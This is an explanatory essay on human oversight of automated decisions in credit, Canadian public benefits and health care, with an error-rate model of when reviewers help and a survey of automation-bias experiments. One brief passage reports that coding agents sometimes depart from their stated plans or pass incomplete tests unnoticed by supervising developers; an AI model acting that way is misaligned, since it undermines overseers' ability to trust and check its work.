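The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, give the refused applicant more help. A lender that refuses credit must give her the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must reflect the factors the lender actually considered, and it isn't enough to say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or meet the lender's internal standards. The duty applies whether software or a person made the decision, so American borrowers don't need a ruling like the EU's SCHUFA judgment for it to cover credit scores.

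This requirement limits which models a lender can safely use. If the lender can't work out why the software gave an applicant a low score, it can't write her an accurate letter. The rule makes no exception for complex models, so the lender must either use a method that reliably identifies the main factors or choose a simpler model.

The letter also lets the applicant check the decision. If it gives "insufficient income" as a reason, she may realise that the software missed her second job. No validator would have found that error, because the model can be sound while one of its inputs is wrong. But the letter doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, even though it wouldn't tell her how many more years she needed. The letter comes only after the refusal and doesn't entitle her to a new decision.

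Whether a bank gains more from validators or from an employee who approves each case therefore depends on where its errors come from. Validators can more easily find a fault that has a small effect on thousands of applicants, and they can have the whole model changed. They also take no part in individual decisions, as Baum and Laux recommend for a second overseer. An employee who has the payslips can more easily spot a wrong income figure and correct it before the applicant is refused. If the bank already has good validation, adding an employee who sees only the score and the model's inputs would probably achieve little unless he could also telephone the applicant.

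### Canada's four impact levels

Errors in automated decisions about benefits harmed large numbers of people in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, which gives governments strong reason to control such decisions. Canada's federal government requires stronger safeguards when the stakes are higher. Under the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it uses a system to make or support decisions about people. The assessment assigns the system one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV).

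The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision. A department therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone sign off on the output, as a company might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Under the directive's 2023 text, software at Levels I and II may decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, and the process must include specific points for human intervention. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, must approve a Level IV system.

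The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 to improve transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. A draft from the previous November, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (Government of Canada, 2024), kept the division between Levels II and III but described the human's work more fully. At the upper levels, people would review the system's output for "accuracy and appropriateness". At the lower levels, they would take part in quality assurance and be able to override decisions. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use them to find and correct faults, which is similar to what banks were asked to do under SR 11-7.

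Explanations also become more specific as the level rises. Under the draft, a department must publish a general description of how a Level I system works. From Level II upwards, it must also tell a person who is refused a benefit the main factors behind the output and how officers used it. The right to challenge a decision is the same at every level. Every department must tell people about the appeal routes they already have, but the directive doesn't create a new one.

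### How a system gets its level

Much depends on a system's level, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets by score. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77. A system reaches Level III at 51% of the risk points, or roughly 86. If the department earns at least 80% of the points for precautions, the system's risk score falls by 15%.

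That discount can remove the requirement for a human decision. A system with 90 risk points scores 53% and falls in Level III. Enough precautions lower its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where software may decide alone. One argument for the discount is that good testing and record-keeping can prevent errors that a hurried official would miss. But the department answers the questions about itself, and it earns some of the points for measures, such as protecting privacy, that don't make a wrong refusal less likely.

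Two other features could understate the risk. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for effects on people. Under the instructions, a team that doesn't know an answer must also choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensible for questions about precautions, since it denies the department credit it may not deserve, but on questions about risk it makes the system look safer because the team knows less about it.

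Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an undated assessment under older rules, shows what a low rating can mean for claimants. The department had to recalculate about 300,000 unemployment-insurance claims a year when new information arrived, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. It trained a model on past claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit. The department would close the cases where the model predicted "no change" so that officers could concentrate on the rest.

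The department answered that its clients weren't particularly vulnerable and that the decisions would have little or no impact on their economic interests. The system scored 30 points and was rated Level I, which at that time required no outside review, staff training or notice to claimants. The assessment gives the model's accuracy in identifying unchanged claims as 90%. If this means that nine in ten closed cases needed no change, closing 100,000 cases would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Some would keep money they weren't owed, but others would be underpaid, which the department called the worst case.

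Its main safeguards were random spot checks by staff and a full recalculation for anyone who inquired. Staff could override the system, and the department logged the overrides. Spot checks correct only the cases that staff select. A recalculation depends on a claimant suspecting an error, and without a notice she might not know that software had closed her case. The system also couldn't produce reasons for its output. The 2024 draft would at least have extended the notice requirement to Level I. Employment and Social Development Canada's *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* lists the model among the systems the department currently uses.

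### The three sectors compared

The table covers American decision-support software that is exempt from device rules, credit models at American banks, and Canadian federal benefits systems.

| | Health care | Bank lending | Public benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who oversees** | The treating doctor | Validators with enough independence and standing; sometimes also an employee who approves loans | Levels I–II: staff who check quality. Levels III–IV: an official who makes the final decision |
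| **When** | Before she treats the patient | Normally before the model's first use, then during monitoring | Before launch, through the impact assessment; at Levels III–IV, also before each decision |
| **With what information** | The software's purpose, inputs, testing and limits, plus the patient's details | The model's design and data, and how approved borrowers repaid | The assessment, system documentation and training, with more required at higher levels |
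| **Power to stop** | She can reject the advice for her patient | Validators can have the model changed; an employee can override one decision if the bank allows it | The official can decide differently; senior approvers can refuse to let a Level III or IV system operate |
| **Record** | Her reasons for departing from the advice, under the medical boards' guidance | Model inventory, documentation and validation findings | Published assessment and documented decisions; the 2024 draft adds a log of overrides and complaints |
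| **Remedy for the person affected** | A complaint to the licensing board or a negligence claim; the FDA guidance creates no rights | Specific reasons for a refusal, but no right to a new decision | An explanation and the existing routes of appeal |

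## Arguments and models: when a human check can reduce harm

Canada's directive on automated decisions requires an official to make the final decision at the upper impact levels. Suppose a benefits agency's software recommends stopping disability payments to 10,000 people, and an official must approve each recommendation before it takes effect. Whether she protects the claimants depends partly on her position in the agency and partly on simple arithmetic.

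### Power, knowledge, attention and motive

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz and colleagues argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The benefits official could lack any of these four.

An overseer has causal power if she can change what happens to the claimant. A "continue payment" button gives her none if the money stops anyway, just as a broken stop button gives none to a worker beside a factory robot. Sterz and colleagues call these pseudo-options. An override that takes an hour of paperwork is unattractive, but it is still a real option.

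Epistemic access means that the official reviewing a recommendation knows enough about the case and about what she can do. She doesn't have to understand the whole model. But if the software recommends stopping a woman's payments because she missed a medical examination, the official needs to see that reason and the letter showing that the woman was in hospital that day.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. An official on her ninetieth file of the day may lose focus in much the same way. The job causes the lapse, although a more conscientious colleague might last longer.

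The official has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees a university admissions tool could have all the power, knowledge and self-control he needs, and use them to reject applicants of colour whom the software ranked highly. Conflicting duties are probably a more common problem. The official may also have a target for cutting spending, or have to file a report each time she overrides the software. Sterz and colleagues warn that such reports can discourage justified overrides. The American medical boards' advice might do the same.

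Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so they summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight failed than for predicting that it will work, because the official's knowledge counts as sufficient only if it is enough to achieve the purpose of her oversight, and her agency can't establish that from a job description.

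*Keeping an Eye on AI* breaks the conditions into parts that are easier to check. An overseer can lack knowledge because the information isn't available, because she doesn't notice it or because she misinterprets it, and each problem needs a different remedy. In the example, the hospital letter might be missing from the file, she might overlook it on page 40, or she might think it's about a different appointment.

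The framework also distinguishes oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which someone watches results across many cases and can have the system redesigned, and from "compliance" oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. The official can help one claimant who was in hospital, but someone else has to change the software so that it stops treating hospital patients as absentees. Gaube, Langer, Miller and their co-authors tried the framework on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They showed that people could use it to find gaps in an oversight plan, but they didn't measure whether harm fell.

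### How often the reviewer has to be right

Suppose 2% of the software's recommendations are wrong, so that 200 of the 10,000 people should keep their benefit. The official will correct some of these mistakes, but she will also mistakenly overturn some of the 9,800 correct recommendations.

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong recommendations that she corrects, and *o* the share of right ones that she wrongly overturns. For a yes-or-no decision, the error rate after her review is:

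*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Her review reduces the total only if she corrects more errors than she adds, so *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*. Rearranged, the condition is:

*c*/*o* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

With an error rate of 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so the official reduces errors only if she is more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong recommendation as a right one. Suppose she reviews 10,000 recommendations and corrects 60% of the 200 wrong ones, which leaves 80 errors. If she wrongly overturns 1% of the right ones, she adds 98 errors, and the final error rate is 1.78%, slightly better than the software alone. If she wrongly overturns 2%, she adds 196, and the rate rises to 2.76%, which is worse than the software alone even though she left 98% of the correct recommendations unchanged.

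In other words, more than half of her overrides must be right. At the 1% rate, 120 of her 218 overrides (55%) are right. At the 2% rate, only 38% are. An agency can therefore re-examine only the overridden cases to find out whether its reviewers reduce the number of errors. To learn how many errors remain, it would also have to sample the approvals.

Review reduces errors more easily if the official sees only the doubtful cases. Suppose the software can pick out 1,000 recommendations that contain 150 of the 200 errors. The official reviews those, and the rest go through unchecked. Even if she wrongly overturns 2% of the correct recommendations she reviews, she corrects 90 errors and adds 17, and the overall error rate falls to 1.27%. This works only if the software's uncertainty is a good guide to where its errors are. The EDPS warns that systems often can't detect when a case is beyond their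 competence, and that some have no way to pass a case to a person even when they register high uncertainty.

### When some errors are worse than others

Wrongly stopping a payment can do more harm than wrongly continuing one, which a simple count of errors ignores. A claimant who loses her benefit may lose her home, whereas an overpayment costs the agency some money, part of which it may recover. If a wrongly stopped payment does five times as much harm, the software alone causes 1,000 units of harm (200 × 5). With the official who wrongly overturns 2%, the total falls to 596 units, made up of 80 missed errors at five units each and 196 overpayments at one unit each. Her review reduces the harm by about two-fifths, even though the agency makes more errors.

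Human review can also increase harm when wrongly overturning a decision is the worse mistake. An automatic safety system that shuts down a power plant, with an operator who can cancel the shutdown, could have the same error rates. A needless shutdown loses some output, but cancelling a necessary one could destroy the plant. If the second mistake is five times as bad, which is surely an underestimate, even the operator who cancels only 1% of necessary shutdowns raises the harm from 200 units to 570.

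In general, for the check to reduce harm, the official's *c*/*o* must exceed (1 − *e*)/*e* times the ratio of the harm of an error she adds to the harm of an error she corrects. Someone has to decide how to weigh those harms, and that isn't a technical decision. A finance ministry and a disability charity would probably weigh them differently.

### A second reviewer

Adding a second official seems likely to catch more wrong recommendations. If each official catches 60% of them and the two err independently, the second catches 60% of the 40% that the first missed, so together they catch 84%.

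As with two examiners of the same face match, the gain depends on that independence. If both officials read the same file and catch only the 60% of errors that are obvious from it, the second adds nothing. Having two overseers can also blur responsibility, a risk *Keeping an Eye on AI* found when it applied its framework to hiring. If each official relies on the other and catches only 40%, the pair catches 64%, barely more than the 60% one attentive official would catch.

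The agency must also decide what happens when the two officials disagree. If either can overturn a recommendation, and each wrongly overturns 1% of the right ones, the pair wrongly overturns almost 2%. The final error rate is then 2.27%, worse than with no review, despite the higher catch rate. If both must agree to overturn, the rate falls to 1.29%. But with wrongful stops weighted at five, letting either official save a claimant's benefit causes 355 units of harm, compared with 641 when both must agree. All these figures assume independence.

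### Why better software gets worse review

The model so far treats the official's catch rate as fixed, which is its weakest assumption. When errors are rare, checking seldom finds anything. In a test in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI model reviewed figures that another had extracted from company accounts. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. At 2%, it would take 27 minutes to save an expected 12. The AI reviewer almost always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near the break-even error rate.

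A human reviewer faces the same trade-off as those non-human ones. The benefits official may have even less reason to check, since a missed error mostly harms the claimant. An agency could pay her to stay alert, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school find that the pay required rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

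*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, and that even motivated ones can review only so much. It also shows how higher volume can outweigh better accuracy. In its example, if AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications than before.

Suppose the benefits software improves until only 0.5% of its recommendations are wrong, and the share of errors the official catches falls from 60% to 30%. She now reduces the number of errors only if she wrongly overturns fewer than about 15 of the 9,950 correct recommendations.

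### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described other problems in factories and cockpits besides the "impossible task" of checking a machine that outperforms its operator. She argued that designers who see operators as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Operators then have to watch the machine, which people do badly, and take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

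She cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on the display. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. He also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to develop this feel, whereas someone responding to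 an alarm may have only seconds. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had learned the job by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack their skills. Researchers have since reported a similar loss of skill among doctors who use AI.

She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Machines should fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is out of control. If a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them using a method and speed that the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

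Most of today's AI agents work too fast for people to follow. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers who supervise coding agents often trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time, but they miss cases where an agent departs from its plan or the tests are incomplete.

The argument applies less well to the benefits official. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure, and a disability claim can usually wait a day. Loss of skill is a greater concern for the official. If she has only ever approved recommendations, she has never assessed a claim from the beginning and may not recognise a bad assessment.

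### Green's case against oversight policies

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes from experiments and court data that people mostly can't provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. He argues that the policies also cause harm, because governments and the public accept software they might otherwise have rejected, believing that a person will catch its mistakes.

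Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court relied on judges' discretion to address its concerns about errors, bias and due process. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that must not change any is useless. A court could coherently treat a score as one factor among several, but that doesn't explain why a score that made no difference was worth having.

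Green also argues that if an agency expects its staff to override a program often, it should improve the program or stop using it. The error model supports this argument, because review looks most successful when the software is worst. If 20% of recommendations are wrong, an official who corrects 60% of them and wrongly overturns 2% of the rest cuts the error rate by more than half. The agency can cite that reduction as proof that its safeguard works, even though 9.6% of the decisions are still wrong.

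Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead, in two stages. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the answer would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

- If the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, software should do most or all of the work.
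- If the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion, people should decide alone.
- In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

Under Green's proposal, any agency that planned to rely on human oversight would first need evidence that the oversight works, from experiments with members of the public and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would then review the agency's justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Green's local model for this review is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology.

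The demand for evidence is the strongest part of this proposal in principle, but institutions can also comply superficially, and Canada's self-scored impact assessments allow this. Green's criticism applies more to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the EU's AI Act, because an organisation can sometimes avoid Article 22 by adding a person to the process, while a vendor can't escape the AI Act's high-risk category that way.

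### The moral crumple zone

Green also objects that oversight policies shift blame from the leaders who chose a system to the staff who operate it. He cites Austria's public employment service, which praised its algorithm for sorting job seekers as objective. When criticised, the agency called the algorithm just a "second opinion" subject to human review. It could then blame its staff for bad results while still crediting the algorithm for good ones.

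*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) traces this pattern through well-known accidents. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the emergency pumps that had started automatically, and part of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

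Elish argues that "human error" usually means the operator's error, and leaves out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. She doesn't claim that the operators did nothing wrong.

Rules can shift blame for a failure onto the human operator. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, two of whom had spent most of their careers monitoring highly automated aircraft, raised the nose when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. Under the certification standard the autopilot hadn't malfunctioned, so the failure could only be attributed to the pilots.

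Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software fault, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. She relies on a few famous cases and their press coverage, which show how operators become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over, but not how often this happens.

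Her concept closely matches the conditions Sterz and colleagues set out. A person in a moral crumple zone takes the blame without having had the power, knowledge or self-control that would make them responsible. People seem to sense when they lack these conditions. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to its crash, than those who had one.

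### What a person offers besides a lower error rate

Reducing errors is only one reason to require human oversight. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, distinguish several roles for the human. Some are corrective, but a person may also keep a service running when the machine fails, justify a decision, protect the dignity of the people affected or be accountable to them.

The argument for human review most closely related to accuracy is that officials can handle unusual cases. Software applies what it learned from past cases, and there may be none like that of a claimant who missed her examination because a flood had closed the road. Such cases are so rare that they barely affect the average error rate, and a test on old records may not include them. An official can recognise that the rule about missed examinations was never meant for floods. Green accepts that some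 decisions need such discretion, but he doubts that people exercise it well once they have seen a score, because they give more weight to whatever the algorithm emphasises. The argument is therefore strongest if the official can learn about the flood independently of the software and has the authority to act on it.

Contestability is the ability to challenge a decision before someone who can change it. In the error model, this kind of review can reduce errors more easily. Suppose 20% of the claimants who appeal have lost their benefit wrongly, compared with 2% of everyone whose payments the software would stop. The reviewer then needs to be only four times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, instead of 49 times. Claimants also bring new information, which should raise her catch rate. But appeals help only the people who make them, and Green points out that many people lack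 the knowledge or means to do so, and that the harm has often happened by the time they get a remedy. An agency could reduce that harm by continuing to pay claimants until it has heard their appeals.

The argument from dignity, like the loan applicant's wish to be heard by a person, would hold even if human review corrected no errors. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson develop a version of it in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the idea is that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the laws they apply. A judge could one day be a defendant, and a benefits official could become disabled, but software can't be in either position.

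If a human decides less accurately than a machine, claimants suffer from the extra errors, even if the process treats them with more dignity. A person who wrongly loses her benefit after a sympathetic interview may well have preferred a correct decision from a machine. The dignity argument also does not support token review. If an official signs a letter after glancing at the file for ten seconds, nobody has heard the claimant, and the agency has misled her into thinking someone did.

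Responsibility is also a reason for a human check, even if the check doesn't improve accuracy. Elish agrees that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the way that people can. But an official who signs off on a decision is responsible for it only if she has the time, information and authority to decide differently. Crootof and colleagues therefore want policymakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just inserting a person into it. If the agency can't give the official that time, information and authority, whoever bought the software and set her caseload should answer for a wrongly stopped payment.

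## Controlled experiments on people reviewing AI output

Experiments can measure how many of a program's wrong recommendations people correct and how many right ones they overturn, because researchers choose cases whose correct answers they already know. A benefits agency seldom knows either number for its own officials. Researchers can also test how a similar group of people decides without the software.

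### Hiring and lending with a fair or a biased AI

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran an experiment on the kind of oversight the EU's AI Act requires. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, tested whether professionals would stop an AI from discriminating against applicants for jobs and loans.

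The researchers needed applicants whose performance they knew, so in February 2023 they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany and gave them two tasks. The first, adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes, stood in for doing a job. In the second, which stood in for repaying a loan, each person received 100 units of experimental money, saw it grow to 300, and chose how much to send back to the lender.

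The team then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality. The generic version strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 saw the fair AI's grades and 477 saw the generic AI's. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the people using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

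This warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, and afterwards rated the two as equally fair. But they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI graded one applicant far above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Bankers made less money by ignoring the AI. In the longer report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), bankers with the generic AI got back an average of 110 units per loan, while following every recommendation would have returned 120. Bankers without AI got 109, which was no better than choosing at random. The researchers therefore concluded that the bankers showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The AI's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because the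 team had no separate set of applicants to test it on.

Despite this aversion, the AI's bias still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, although the longer report shows this reversal mainly among male professionals. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI didn't reduce the bias against Italians, since reviewers could still see each applicant's nationality and act on it.

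Reviewers can mostly ignore an AI's advice and still pick up its prejudices. Suppose the AI changes only one hiring choice in twenty. That hardly affects the overall quality of the decisions, but if most of the changes favour men, a company that hires thousands of people will end up with noticeably fewer women. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that reviewers are filtering out discrimination.

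The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They generally saw their role as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one interviewee in finance. The interviewees believed they were better than an AI at judging soft qualities, such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

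A sample of thirteen volunteers can't show how common these attitudes are, but it does suggest that many reviewers could lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, because a bank employee who sees his job as protecting the bank has little reason to look for unfairness to applicants. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), says that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

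### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

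| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group got fewer than half of the cases right when the AI's suggestion was misleading. That group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high on the scale, a mistake that would tend to send healthy women for more tests.

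The radiologists also got about a fifth of the ratings wrong when the suggestion was right. The figures in the table imply that the inexperienced group rated about 62% of the 40 images correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%, so the most experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the system and the others were less accurate.

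However, the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than those with right ones, which could explain some of the gap. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a newer pilot study that compared the same readers with and without AI. Ten readers assessed 60 cases alone, and six weeks later with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. For the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

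The tool's false alarms did much less damage. On 14 healthy cases where it had marked something, the readers correctly dismissed 39%, up from 21% when they read alone. Having already read the cases once might explain some of that improvement, but it can hardly explain why they found fewer cancers. Eye tracking also showed that they looked slightly less often, and for slightly less time, at the cancers the tool had missed. Unmarked images seem to have reassured the readers more than marked ones alarmed them. Such reassurance also counts as automation bias in the FDA's broader sense.

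Radiologists deferred to an AI when recruiters and bankers mostly didn't, probably partly because their tasks differed. An applicant's profile was a short table that any recruiter could feel qualified to judge, whereas a mammogram is hard to read and a second opinion is welcome. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions. The recruiters and bankers had no feedback on their AI's accuracy, and some complained about this in the interviews.

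### Risk scores for defendants

Some American courts use a risk score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, built a similar score from five facts about each defendant, including age and previous convictions, and tested it with 554 people recruited online. Each participant read descriptions of 25 real defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers knew what had happened.

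Participants predicted better with the score than without it, but still worse than the score alone. Those without it predicted a violation for 17.7% of the defendants who hadn't committed one. This false-positive rate was 14.8% for participants who saw the score and 10.1% for the score alone. Only 24% of the participants who saw the score made better predictions than it did. More confident participants tended to perform worse, and participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy in the cases they saw.

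The score also affected predictions about black and white defendants differently, even though it didn't use race. When the score was higher than estimates by people who hadn't seen it, it influenced predictions about black defendants 26% more strongly than predictions about white defendants. Participants went above the score in 30% of their predictions about black defendants, compared with 22% for white defendants.

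Green and Chen think some of this was double counting. A participant might see a long list of convictions and raise her estimate, although the score already reflected them. Black defendants in the data had more convictions on average, so the mistake affected them more. A court that tested only the score would have missed this problem.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

Security decisions often leave less time for thought. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In each of ten rounds, respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer.

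People with a moderate background in AI relied on it most, switching their answers after its advice 25% of the time. The rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% among those with the most. The researchers attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

Switching was sometimes the right choice, however, because the AI's advice was sometimes correct. A lower switching rate might mean that the better-informed respondents were more discerning, or only that they were more stubborn. Another result from Horowitz and Kahn supports the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the accuracy of switches rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%.

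Describing the AI as extensively tested, rather than still in training, made respondents only about two percentage points more likely to switch. People who distrusted AI in general paid little attention to this description.

The study's main weakness is that its respondents did the task poorly. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing. The researchers argued that the public could stand in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft, because they saw no reason to expect a difference. A follow-up study casts doubt on this. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) reports that 236 US Army cadets were less than half as likely as 702 members of the public to trust a mistaken AI.

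### Rare targets

In most of these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than an organisation would tolerate. Errors are usually rarer in real use, which makes each one easier to miss. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) demonstrated this effect in an experiment modelled on baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

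The volunteers stopped searching sooner when tools were rare, which is natural when "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer. If 100 of 10,000 bags contained something dangerous, a screener would overlook seven of them at the lower miss rate and 30 at the higher one. If an airport installs an AI that removes most of the dangerous bags first, such bags will be even rarer among those she checks, so she may miss an even larger share of them.

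The same thing could happen to a doctor who checks scans that an AI has cleared. It is less certain that it happens to someone reading a benefits file, because she doesn't have to spot the error at a glance, and a checklist can make her look at the relevant page every time.

### When a person and an AI together beat either alone

The fullest summary of this research is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two, people or AI, working alone. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

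That average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, as happened in an experiment on classifying images of birds. But when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's own, as happened in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews.

| Task | Measure | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
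| Classifying birds | Correct answers | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Correct answers | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Predicting pretrial violations (Green and Chen) | False positives (lower is better) | 17.7% | 10.1% | 14.8% |
| Hiring with the generic AI (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Sums by the chosen applicant | 59 | 65 | 60 |
| Lending with the generic AI (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Units repaid per 100 lent | 109 | 120 | 110 |

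Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. For example, someone who knows birds well can tell that the AI has confused two similar species, while someone who can barely recognise a fake review has no good basis for overruling a system that is better at it.

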